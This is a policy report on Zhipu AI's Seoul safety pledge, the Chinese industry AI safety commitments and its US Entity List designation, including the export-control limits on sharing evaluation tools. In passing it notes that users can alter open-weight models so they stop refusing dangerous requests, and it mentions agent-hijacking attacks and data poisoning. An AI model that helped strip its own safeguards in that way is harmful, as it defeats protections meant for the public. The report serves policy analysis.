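# Chinese AI Firms' Frontier Safety Commitments and the US Entity List

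## Zhipu, the safety pledges and the Entity List

Zhipu AI is a Beijing company that develops large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Its models are called GLM, and since 2025 it has called itself Z.ai outside China. In May 2024 Zhipu became the first Chinese company to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises that 16 AI companies made at an international summit in Seoul. Eight months later the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, alleging that it was helping to modernise China's military. Suppliers need a licence to send listed organisations any goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. Evidence is scattered on whether the listing changed how willing Zhipu and other Chinese AI firms are to take part in safety norms.

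### The company

Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Zhipu in 2019, and the company began releasing GLM models in March 2021, according to the *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tests AI models and is part of the US Commerce Department, which sanctioned Zhipu. GLM stands for General Language Model. The original training method removed random stretches of a text and had the model fill them in.

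Zhipu's early money came mostly from China's large technology companies. In 2023 it raised 2.5 billion yuan, about $350 million, from Alibaba, Tencent, Meituan, Ant Group, Xiaomi and the venture capital firm HongShan, among others. In May 2024, the month Zhipu signed the pledge at the Seoul summit, the Saudi investor Prosperity7 Ventures joined a $400 million round that valued the company at about $3 billion.

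In July 2026, five people, including Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, and its chief executive, Zhang Peng, still held just under 30% of the shares together with three partnerships. They had agreed to vote as a bloc, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026). HKEX's *Trading Arrangement Notices* (2026) show that Knowledge Atlas Technology was Zhipu's legal English name until that month, when it became Z.AI Co., Ltd.

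On 8 January 2026, almost a year after the sanction, Zhipu sold shares to the public in Hong Kong at HK$116.20 each. It was the first developer of large language models anywhere to go public, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu AI Soars in Hong Kong Stock Market Debut*. Eleven cornerstone investors, institutions that commit to buy before an offering opens, took just under HK$3 billion of the roughly HK$4.3 billion of shares on offer. They included Taikang Life Insurance and GF Fund Management, according to Pandaily's *Zhipu AI Launches Hong Kong IPO With HK$3 Billion in Cornerstone Commitments*.

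Zhipu did not offer these shares to Americans. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Full Exercise of the Over-Allotment Option* attributes this to a US rule on outbound investment that took effect in January 2025. That rule is separate from the Entity List, to which Zhipu was added the same month. The terms of a further share sale in July 2026 did allow large institutional buyers in the United States to take part.

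The company's market value was HK$57.5 billion after the first day of trading and passed HK$1 trillion in June 2026, as Feng reported in *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion after GLM-5.2 release* (2026). By mid-July it had fallen to about US$65 billion, roughly half the peak. On 1 September the shares traded at HK$1,230, more than ten times the offering price.

Zhipu's business is small by comparison. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of 954 million yuan, about $142 million, and a net loss of 2.1 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss*. Investors have covered the gap. The July sale was to bring in up to HK$31.4 billion, and in September Zhipu completed a financing of about $5 billion in shares and convertible bonds, according to TechNode's *Z.ai completes around US$5 billion financing for next-generation GLM models* (2026).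 Zhipu also plans to sell shares in mainland China, which shareholders approved in June. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Clarification Announcement* (2026) denied press reports that the company was retreating from that plan.

CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June 2026, was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. Its general ability was close to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, then six months old. A successor, GLM-5.4, reached coding-service subscribers on 23 November, before Zhipu had published a full technical description, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). Zhipu has also moved towards Chinese hardware. In July the press reported that it had completed a one-gigawatt computing centre with only domestic chips, as Chang noted in *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (2026).

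Zhipu grew, raised billions of dollars and kept releasing models after the sanction, so a lack of money is a poor explanation for anything it failed to publish in 2026. If the sanction had crippled the company, it might have stopped its safety work for lack of money or staff, whatever it thought of safety norms.

### Pledges, frameworks, open weights and the list

A frontier AI safety commitment is a voluntary public promise by a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models to look for severe dangers in those models and act on what it finds. No regulator enforces the promise, and a company that breaks it risks mainly its reputation. The UK government's press release of 21 May 2024 announcing the Seoul commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, names 16 signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Samsung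 and Mistral. Zhipu is the only Chinese company on the list. In the same release, Zhang Peng described AI safety as a "crucial responsibility". China has its own pledge, the AI Safety Commitments of its AI Industry Alliance. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, runs it.

A risk framework is a document in which a developer explains how it will keep such a promise. The developer names the severe risks it will test for, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. It then sets a risk threshold, the level of capability or danger it considers too high, and states what it will do if a model reaches that level, such as adding safeguards, delaying the release or stopping development. The Seoul signatories promised to publish such frameworks and, in the most extreme case, to "not develop or deploy a model or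 system at all". Each company sets its own thresholds, so a framework can be strict or nearly empty, and having one is only weak evidence of caution.

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Zhipu releases most of its main models this way. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading it from the model-sharing site Hugging Face and running it on its own servers. A developer that offers a model only through its own website or paid service can filter requests, watch for abuse and switch the model off. Once the weights are public, it can do none of this for copies that other people run. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the filters remain on the company's servers. Users can also alter the weights so that the model no longer refuses dangerous requests. An open-weight developer therefore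 has to fulfil most of a safety promise before release.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the Entity List, a US export control list. It can list a company, university, government body or individual if officials have "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. A committee of the Departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy, joined in some cases by the Treasury, makes the decisions. Adding a name takes a majority vote, and removing one takes a unanimous vote.

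The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out these rules in *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), the 15 January announcement that accompanied Zhipu's listing. BIS added 11 Chinese organisations that day, ten of them for advancing China's military modernisation through AI research. The stated grounds did not concern how safely anyone built or released a model, and Zhipu's signature at Seoul neither caused nor prevented its listing.

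### Timeline

- **21 May 2024:** Sixteen companies, including Zhipu, sign the Seoul commitments.
- **December 2024:** China's AI Industry Alliance issues the Chinese industry commitments, with 17 companies as the first signatories.
- **15 January 2025:** BIS announces the Entity List additions that cover Zhipu.
- **February 2025:** Two more Chinese companies join the signatories of the Seoul commitments.
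- **3 December 2026:** DeepSeek, a developer of open-weight models in Hangzhou, publishes a policy on severe AI risks, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

The order of these events is weak evidence about whether the listing affected Chinese companies' safety commitments. The two Chinese companies that joined in February 2025 did so within weeks of the listing and may have decided to join before it. DeepSeek's policy came almost two years after the listing, when the market was very different.

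### What it means to take part

Outsiders cannot observe willingness directly, but four kinds of conduct can serve as proxies for it. A sanction could increase some of them and reduce others.

Signing a pledge is the easiest step to count, because signatures are public and dated. It also takes the least effort, and signatures tend to stay in place because a company that loses interest can simply do nothing. Zhipu signed the Seoul pledge before it was added to the Entity List, so its signature is little evidence of its attitude since then. Signatures are more informative for companies that had not yet signed in January 2025 and had to decide knowing what had happened to Zhipu.

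Publishing a risk framework takes more work and exposes a company to criticism. The timing makes it hard to tell whether the listing affected this step. The Seoul signatories were to release their thresholds before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, 26 days after BIS announced the listing. If Zhipu missed that date, the sanction is one possible reason. But the company had more than eight months to write the document and was on the list for only the last few weeks of that time.

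A third form of participation is disclosing the results of a company's own tests of its model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. This is the best of the four forms for comparison over time, because a developer can choose whether to report results with each new model. When Zhipu released GLM-5.2, it advertised the model's coding scores, but CAISI found no results from the company on safeguards, hacking ability or resistance to attacks that hijack an AI agent. This was 17 months after the listing, and it is a change only if Zhipu used to report more.

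A sanction is most likely to disrupt a firm's work with foreign safety bodies, because that work needs a willing partner and an American one might hesitate to deal with a listed firm. But official contact was already limited before January 2025. In November 2024 the Commerce Department hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. China was not among the network's ten founding members, although some Chinese experts attended individual sessions. Observers could not tell whether the organisers had excluded China or China had been slow to set up its own institute, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), an analysis from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. A Chinese counterpart appeared just before the Paris summit, as a consortium of eight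 institutions that included Tsinghua and CAICT but no AI companies. Any absence of joint work between Zhipu and foreign institutes could therefore be due as much to relations between governments as to the Entity List.

Outside testing does not by itself count as cooperation by the developer. CAISI could examine GLM-5.2 without Zhipu's help because the model's weights were publicly available.

### Three hypotheses

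The listing may have reduced participation. Zhipu had joined an initiative led by Western governments and their allies, and the US government sanctioned it within the year. Its managers could reasonably have concluded that good conduct on safety did not help them with the US government, and managers at unlisted Chinese firms could have drawn the same lesson. If so, Zhipu should have published less after January 2025 than before, or fallen behind unlisted Chinese firms. New Chinese signatures on international pledges should also have largely stopped.

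The listing may instead have made no difference. Different departments in a company usually handle export licences and safety documents, and Chinese regulation, competition or the habits of open-weight developers may matter far more to what a firm publishes. If so, Zhipu and its unlisted Chinese peers should have changed what they publish at about the same pace, with no visible break in early 2025. But the lack of a visible break would be weak evidence for this hypothesis, because sparse data can also hide a real effect. Zhipu is the only Chinese company that signed at Seoul before the listing, and one firm is not enough to establish a trend.

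The remaining hypothesis is that the sanction gave firms a reason to show more safety work. A company that the US government has accused of military ties has an interest in looking responsible to everyone else, and Zhipu wanted foreign customers and investors. They are a likelier audience for a risk framework than BIS, since removal from the Entity List requires a unanimous vote and a framework seems unlikely to secure one. Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, did call the list a tool to "shape behavior" and spoke of incentives for those who work with the United States. But the removals he announced that day were of three Indian nuclear and rare-earth organisations, and BIS justified them by energy cooperation with India. If the hypothesis holds, Zhipu should have disclosed more after the listing than before it, and more than comparable firms that faced no such accusation.

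More than one hypothesis can also be true at once, each for a different kind of conduct. A listed firm might lose contact with American institutes, sign every safety pledge offered in China, and publish as few test results as before.

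## What the Seoul and Chinese commitments promise

Zhipu signed the Seoul safety commitments in May 2024 and the Chinese industry commitments that December, before it was added to the Entity List. The other Chinese companies that had made safety commitments by then had signed only the Chinese ones. Both sets cover safety testing, transparency and internal organisation. They differ most on what a company should do with a model that is too dangerous to release.

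### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments consist of an opening pledge, a list of good practices and eight numbered paragraphs under three headings called outcomes. The full text appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in an online archive of AI laws and policies. The commitments cover only frontier AI, which the signatories define as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The signatories set no test of how close a model must be to the most advanced ones. A company several months behind the leaders could therefore argue that it has no such model and that the commitments do not apply to it, though this would be an awkward argument for a company that chose to sign.

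Under the first outcome, companies promise to identify, assess and manage risks. They will assess these risks at every stage of a model's life, including before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. They will look at what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. They should also consider outside test results, such as those from independent evaluators or the companies' own governments.

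Each company also has to set risk thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it, and monitor how close its models come to them. It has to explain how it chose each threshold and give specific examples of situations that would cross it. It can define a threshold by a model's abilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people will use the model, but it should be possible to check whether a model has crossed it. The signatories did not define "severe" or list the risks companies must cover.

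Companies also promise to explain how they will keep risks below their thresholds and what they will do if a model's risks reach one. They may continue developing or releasing such a model only if they judge that the risk left after safeguards would stay below the threshold. If no safeguards can achieve that, they promise not to develop or release it.

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that could guide someone without scientific training through making a dangerous pathogen. Tests show that its new model can do this, so the company trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter and tests again. If these safeguards hold, the company can release the model. If testers can still get the instructions, it has to improve the safeguards or give up the release. An open-weight developer cannot count on either safeguard after release, so it also has to assess how dangerous the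 model would be without them. The Seoul commitments contain no separate rule for open weights, but companies promise to consider foreseeable misuse, and it is foreseeable that users will remove safeguards.

The last paragraph under this outcome is a promise to keep investing in better risk assessment, thresholds and safeguards.

A single paragraph covers the second outcome, accountability. In it, companies promise to keep all the preceding commitments, continuously review their internal rules, and assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources to the work.

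The third outcome is transparency. Companies promise to publish how they carry out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still share what they withhold with trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate". They also promise to explain "how, if at all," outsiders help assess their models and check that they follow their own frameworks, which a company could do by stating that no outsiders take part.

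The signatories define a company's home government as the government of the country where it is headquartered. For Zhipu, that is the Chinese government, so the company can meet the terms of all eight paragraphs without dealing with an American agency or evaluator. A break with American institutions would not by itself have kept it from complying.

In the opening pledge, companies promised to show what they had done by publishing a framework "focused on severe risks" in time for the next summit, in France. This is the easiest part to check, because it only requires seeing whether a company had a framework online when the summit opened. The text sets no later deadline for companies that joined afterwards. MLex (2025) reported that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February, so on a literal reading they had three days to publish a framework. Companies may change their approach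 over time, but only if they say so publicly and give their reasons.

The list of good practices has no deadline. It includes internal and external red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find how it could cause harm. Companies also promise to protect unreleased model weights from thieves and disloyal staff, to encourage outsiders to report flaws, and to help users recognise AI-generated audio and images.

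The main weakness of the Seoul commitments is that each company tests its own model against its own threshold and decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In the UK government's announcement, Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher and Turing Award winner, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but added that regulation would have to accompany it. Zeng Yi, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, used the same announcement to call for thresholds that work across companies and countries, which the signatories had not promised.

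*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the later frameworks of twelve developers and found many commitments too vague for a reader to predict what a company would decide or determine whether it had kept its word. A company that adopted the best practice of every peer would have scored 54% on the study's scale, three times the median score.

### The Chinese industry commitments

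The first companies to sign the Chinese industry commitments included Zhipu, Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) gives an English text. The signatories describe the pledge as industry self-regulation. They say that safety measures will support "high-quality development" and that self-discipline is key to earning the world's trust.

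Each company promises to name a leader responsible for AI safety and to set up specialised teams for risk assessment and governance. It also promises to manage risk throughout development and deployment, set "realistic safety risk baselines" and adopt "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". The signatories don't explain either phrase. A baseline is usually a minimum standard, and the Chinese wording translated as "realistic" is closer to "suited to actual needs". A company could set its baseline at refusing requests for illegal content without ever considering how dangerous a model would have to be for the company not to release it.

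**Model testing.** Red-teaming experts will test models before each release or update. For large models, they will prioritize general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, along with performance in fields such as industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. Errors in these fields can do harm, but a company could test all these areas thoroughly without finding out whether its model can help someone build a weapon or carry out a major cyberattack.

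**Data security.** Companies promise to detect and deal with data poisoning, the planting of false or harmful material in a model's training data. They also promise to encrypt operational data, control access to it and prevent models from leaking business secrets or users' private information.

**Infrastructure security.** Companies promise to secure the hardware and software that AI systems run on. They will regularly attack their own systems to find weaknesses (penetration testing), prepare emergency procedures, assign responsibilities in advance, and make improvements after an incident.

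**Transparency.** Companies promise to disclose their safety measures and provide clear information about each model's capabilities, areas of use and limitations. They also promise to tell the public about potential risks through model documentation, service agreements or other means. They do not promise a separate document on severe risks, or to publish anything by a set date.

In the commitment on frontier safety research, companies promise to study the risks of new applications, including agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and embodied intelligence, meaning AI in robots and other physical machines. They promise to study several subjects, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements", which is the closest the 2024 text comes to mentioning the danger of losing control of an AI system. The companies promise only to assess that danger and share their findings.

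In July 2025, six months after Zhipu's listing, CAICT led the release of a revised version in Shanghai, together with Tsinghua, Shanghai AI Laboratory and others (汪, 2025, *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布*). Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, compared it with the original in its newsletter *Special Edition* (2025) and found the first five commitments unchanged. The sixth now included preventing risks "in frontier fields" and assessing misuse in high-risk scenarios, but the drafters had removed the references to agents and embodied AI and did not define the frontier risks. At the same event, CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, warned that people could misuse AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, none of which appear in the revised text.

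The revision added a seventh commitment, to take part in international dialogue on AI safety and share experience of managing risks. It still contained no duty to set risk thresholds and no promise to halt.

CAICT has since added a pledge on AI agents, which it launched with 19 other organisations in November 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists eight measures, which include security defences, user protection, technical compatibility between different developers' agents and faster adoption by industry, but not thresholds or halting.

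### The two texts compared

The table compares the Seoul commitments with the original Chinese text of December 2024. Roman numerals refer to the numbered paragraphs or commitments.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | Chinese industry commitments | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal organisation | VI: governance rules, roles and sufficient resources | I: a responsible leader and specialised teams | Close |
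| Risk assessment and red-teaming | I and good practices: assessment throughout a model's life, with internal and external red-teaming for severe threats | II: red-teaming before release or update, with a focus on reliability and fields such as healthcare and finance | Similar method, different risks |
| Risk thresholds | II: a stated point at which severe risk is intolerable, with reasons and examples | I: "realistic safety risk baselines", without a definition | Weak |
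| Safeguards | III: an account of how safeguards keep risks within thresholds | I: processes and measures for identifying and reducing risks | Partial |
| Halting | IV: no development or release if risks cannot stay below thresholds | None | None |
| Better methods and research | V and good practices: investment in risk assessment and safeguards, research on societal risks | VI: research on the risks of frontier applications | Partial |
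| Public information | VII and good practices: how the company carries out the commitments; each model's abilities, limits and proper uses | V: safety measures; each model's abilities, limits, fields of use and potential risks | Close |
| Role of outsiders | VIII: an explanation of how, if at all, they take part | Opening statement only: oversight by "all stakeholders" | Weak |
| Risk framework | Opening pledge: publication by the summit in France | None | None |
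| Training and user data | None | III: protection against poisoning, leaks and unauthorised access | None |
| Security of systems | Good practices: cybersecurity and protection of unreleased weights | IV: monitoring, penetration tests and incident response | Partial |
| Open-source models | No separate rule | I: "appropriate safety measures" | None |

The two pledges also differ in who follows up. The Seoul text does not assign anyone to check compliance. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists only one update since publication, the addition of new signatories on 7 February 2025. The Chinese commitments have a permanent organiser, CAICT, which planned to follow up the revised version with disclosures, testing and verification, according to 汪. By July 2025, CAICT had published summaries of 43 common practices for carrying out the commitments.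 Concordia AI found them fairly generic, with little detail about individual companies.

### Carnegie's convergence argument

*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) is the best-known case that the two pledges are alike. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, published it thirteen days after BIS announced Zhipu's listing. Singer argued that developers in both countries had quietly reached a "surprising consensus" on the need for safeguards. In both pledges, companies promise red-teaming, openness about what their models can and cannot do, and internal structures for safety. Singer found the wording so similar, and in places identical, that he thought the Seoul commitments had directly inspired the Chinese ones.

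He also said that China often launches a domestic version of an international idea, in its own political vocabulary, before joining the international effort. For example, it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks from a summit in Britain. On this view, the Chinese commitments might lead more Chinese companies to sign the Seoul text. The organisers of the Seoul pledge had approached Chinese companies before the summit, so their absence did not necessarily mean they lacked interest.

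The wording supports Singer's account of the Chinese text's origins. Seoul signatories promise to report their models' "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and Chinese signatories promise information on "capabilities, applicable fields, and limitations". Both groups also promise to use AI to address society's greatest or most pressing challenges. The Chinese text also has domestic roots. The same industry alliance published a draft self-discipline pledge in May 2019, five years before Seoul, according to New America's *Translation* (2019). But a Chinese tradition of self-discipline pledges would not explain such similar wording.

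The argument is weaker on what companies have to do. Singer himself pointed out that the Seoul commitments are "fundamentally focused on establishing redlines" and on the steps a company takes when it reaches one. The Chinese text has none. If red lines are the core of the Seoul commitments, the Chinese drafters adopted much of the supporting work, such as teams, tests and disclosures, but left out the decision it should inform. Singer suggested that they omitted red lines because these could have looked too restrictive when the government wanted to show that it welcomed AI after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

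The term "risk baselines" is the strongest support for Singer's view. A company could interpret its baseline as a limit on danger, and CAICT could later define the term that way. State backing might also give the Chinese pledge more force than its wording suggests. Singer noted that the alliance's earlier recommendations had laid the groundwork for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. But CAICT had an opportunity to define the baselines in July 2025 and left the commitment unchanged. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) still described the Chinese commitments as closely mirroring those made in Seoul. That is fair for the topics and much of the language, but it overstates how much the obligations overlap.

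The alliance issued its text the month before Zhipu's listing, so the missing clauses cannot be a reaction to it. The revision that followed the listing still lacked those clauses and added a promise of international cooperation. The texts therefore contain no evidence that the sanction made the Chinese pledge weaker or more inward-looking. However, CAICT and its partners led the revision, so it may be weak evidence of what individual companies wanted.

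### What a signature is evidence of

A company can keep the Chinese commitments in full without doing what it would have promised in Seoul. It could appoint a head of safety, test its model for bad medical advice, encrypt its users' data, attack its own servers to find weaknesses, publish the model's limitations and fund research on agents. It could still release the weights without ever testing whether the model helps with biological weapons or setting a risk threshold. Conversely, a company could publish a strict risk framework and neglect the data protections in the Chinese text.

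The difference matters even though many of the Seoul signatories' frameworks are vague, because outsiders can see from a published framework which risks a company considered and where it set its limits, and can criticise both. The Chinese commitments can leave them with a general description of safety practices and no way to tell whether any result would have stopped a release.

It is therefore fairer to compare Zhipu with its unlisted competitors by what each company published than by how many promises it broke. A company that signed only the Chinese text breaks no promise if it publishes no thresholds, so counting broken promises would make Zhipu look worse than a competitor that behaved the same way. DeepSeek signed only the Chinese text, but 刘 reported that its December 2026 policy includes red lines and a rule against releasing a model whose risks are unacceptable. Its signature two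 years earlier had not obliged it to adopt either.

Zhipu signed both texts, so nothing it did under the Chinese commitments could replace the framework it had promised in Seoul.

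## What the listing forbids and what it leaves lawful

The listing restricts what others may send to Zhipu. It did not prevent the company from publishing the risk framework it had promised in Seoul, but it cuts Zhipu off from some help with that work, mainly unpublished American testing software. American institutions have also avoided listed organisations even where the law allowed contact.

### The rule of 16 January 2025

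The listing took effect on 16 January 2025, when the Federal Register (2025) published the rule. The main entry is Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology, with "Zhipu AI" as an alias. Six more of the ten entities that BIS added for AI research have Zhipu in their names: Beijing Zhipu Future, Beijing Zhipu Linghang, Beijing Zhipu Qingyan, Hangzhou Zhipu Huazhang, Shanghai Zhipu Huanyu and Shenzhen Zhipu Future. The other three are Beijing Lingxin Intelligent, Beijing Yuanyin Intelligent and Nanjing Zhihu Information. Lingxin and Yuanyin have addresses in Zhipu's office building in Beijing. In its reply, included in Geopolitechs' newsletter article *Zhipu AI*, the company refers to "Zhipu and its subsidiaries" and denies that the decision has a factual basis. The ten entries therefore appear to cover a single corporate group.

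BIS gave its reason in one sentence, citing the advancement of China's military modernisation without naming a military customer, contract or product. Export control law allowed BIS to issue the rule without first publishing a draft or inviting comments.

The licence requirement covers every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US export rules for commercial goods, software and technology. That includes ordinary products that an American company could send to an unlisted Chinese firm without a licence. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial, which means that officials refuse a licence unless the applicant persuades them to grant it. A sender who ignores the requirement risks civil or criminal penalties.

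American companies may still deal with listed organisations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025). The listing does not in itself stop a bank from transferring money to Zhipu or an American customer from buying its services. The US Treasury's list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) is much harsher. The Treasury blocks the assets of the people and organisations on it, and Americans generally may not deal with them without a licence, as Harvard's *FAQs for Program and Event Screening* (2025) explains. The January 2025 rule did not put Zhipu on that list.

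A listing did not automatically cover separate companies in the same group until September 2025, when BIS issued a rule extending listings to affiliates. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) suspended that rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026. During the suspension, a Zhipu subsidiary that BIS had not named could receive American goods, as long as it did not act as a front for a listed company. If the suspension ended on schedule, the rule now applies to such subsidiaries.

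Zhipu can ask to be removed from the list. It must send a written request in English, with supporting documents, to the End-User Review Committee, which decides on listings. After a preliminary check by BIS, the committee has 30 days to review the request, and its decision is final. Because the stated reason for the listing is military, the most relevant evidence would probably concern Zhipu's customers and research partners.

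### The "Footnote 4" claim

Geopolitechs reported that Zhipu had also received a "Footnote 4" designation. This footnote extends the licence requirement to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology. A chip foundry outside the United States then needs a licence to send its chips to the listed firm, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

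The newsletter Geopolitechs was wrong to say that section 734.9(e)(2) applied to Zhipu. In the rule's table, all ten AI entries cite only section 744.11 of the regulations, and none has a footnote. The mistake may come from a separate rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security published the same day, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025). That rule added 16 entities, most of them companies of the Chinese chip designer Sophgo. Their entries do have the footnote and cite section 734.9(e)(2).

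The error matters less for AI chips than for other goods, because BIS controls many advanced chips made abroad under a different rule that applies whether or not a company is listed. A foreign manufacturer of less advanced parts generally does not need a licence to supply Zhipu merely because it used American technology.

### Chips, cloud services and unpublished tools

A supplier needs a licence to send Zhipu an American chip, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will probably refuse it. But for advanced AI chips, the listing made little difference in its first year, because Zhipu's unlisted Chinese rivals also need licences. BIS introduced that requirement in November 2023 for any company headquartered in China. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) confirmed that the requirement also applies to those companies' operations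 abroad.

The listing began to matter more in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped presuming denial for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and equivalent or weaker chips, and began to judge applications case by case. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in the Federal Register, sets strict conditions. For example, total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of its shipments to American customers. The easing also excludes organisations on the Entity List, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Unlisted Chinese developers can therefore apply for H200s with some prospect of success, while Zhipu cannot.

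**Cloud services.** Renting computing power from an American cloud company is harder to classify. The listing restricts exports and transfers of items, and a customer who runs a program on a server in Virginia does not receive the server or its chips. On that reading, Zhipu could rent ordinary cloud computing as long as the cloud company did not also send it software or technical information covered by the EAR. A cautious provider might refuse anyway. The rules are clearer for chips that suppliers export to China under the January 2026 policy, because the buyer must prevent listed organisations from using them remotely.

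**Unpublished evaluation tools.** The listing interferes most directly with safety work when an American lab wants to share unpublished testing software. If the lab emails Zhipu a program that measures whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, it exports software and needs a licence that BIS will probably refuse. This applies even if the lab gives the program away for free, and the rule that listed Zhipu contains no exception for safety. Even showing the source code to a Zhipu engineer who is visiting the United States may require a licence, because BIS can treat this as an export.

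The lab could solve the problem by publishing the program. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified software and technology fall outside the EAR once they are publicly available without limits on further distribution, for instance on an open website. But labs have good reasons to keep such tests private, because developers could train their models to pass a public test, and questions detailed enough to measure how much a model helps with a pathogen may be dangerous to release. The ban therefore most affects tests for severe risks, the main subject of the Seoul commitments.

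Zhipu can give help to Americans more easily than it can receive help from them. It could let an American evaluator test a model before release, since the listing does not forbid Americans from receiving things from a listed organisation. The evaluator would need to be more careful with its reply, because unpublished technical advice on repairing a safeguard might count as technology under the EAR, though a public report would not.

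### Research, summits, standards and surveys

Zhipu's staff may read published American research and use most published code. The exemption for published material also covers talks at conferences open to the interested public. It also allows researchers to send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors before publication, if they intend to make it public once a journal or conference accepts it. An American academic and a Zhipu engineer could therefore exchange drafts and data while writing a joint paper on AI safety. The main exceptions to the exemption are certain encryption software and files for making guns.

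Zhipu may also attend summits, because signing a declaration, promising to test a model and discussing policy do not involve an export. The listing was therefore no legal obstacle to Zhipu's presence at the Paris summit in February 2025. A legal problem could arise if an American participant handed out unpublished technical material in a closed session.

Standards bodies are a more delicate case, because their members exchange technical details about how products should work. BIS removed much of the difficulty with a rule in July 2024, six months before it listed Zhipu. The rule places some technology and software outside the EAR when a company releases them to develop or apply a standard that is public or intended for publication (Federal Register, 2024). It covers some cryptographic technology, as well as items that are not on the Commerce Control List (the government's list of sensitive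 products) or are there only for anti-terrorism reasons. American companies can therefore work with Zhipu on a standard format for reporting AI incidents, but they still need a licence to share more sensitive technology.

The simplest case is a safety survey from an American charity, which the listing gives Zhipu no legal reason to leave blank. Zhipu sends information to the charity, and the charity sends only questions that it could publish anyway.

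### Over-compliance

Institutions sometimes avoid a listed organisation even when the law allows the contact. This over-compliance is understandable, because they risk penalties for a mistake but not for refusing a lawful partner. BIS encourages some of this caution by telling companies that "transactions of any nature with listed entities carry a Red Flag", a warning sign that calls for extra care.

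Harvard's October 2025 rules, for example, require staff to check foreign partners against the government's lists even when a project has no funding, and may require this even when nobody is exporting anything. A professor who wanted to run a closed online workshop with Zhipu researchers would have to check them first. Harvard generally does not require checks on people who attend free online events open to the public, or events held entirely on its American campus, unless the content is export-controlled. Joint research with a listed university requires a specialist's review, and Harvard warns that many such projects will be prohibited or restricted. The review takes time and may discourage a researcher who has other possible partners, even though it is not a ban.

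The effect was stronger after BIS listed Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, on 16 May 2019. Six days later, BIS issued a temporary licence so that American firms could keep working with Huawei on standards for 5G mobile networks. It rewrote its rules on standards in 2020, 2022 and 2024. In the 2024 rule, BIS acknowledged that American companies had stopped sharing information in standards bodies because listed organisations took part. Some bodies had also come to see the United States as a poor place to hold meetings.

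In industry comments included in the same rule, one organisation expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed party might attend unless BIS widened the exemption. Another reported that it was missing valuable information about cyber incidents and vulnerabilities, some of it urgent. AI developers would want to exchange similar warnings, for example about a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards. Some of this caution was justified, because the rules did restrict some of these exchanges before July 2024, and BIS agreed that companies could not easily tell which information the rules covered.

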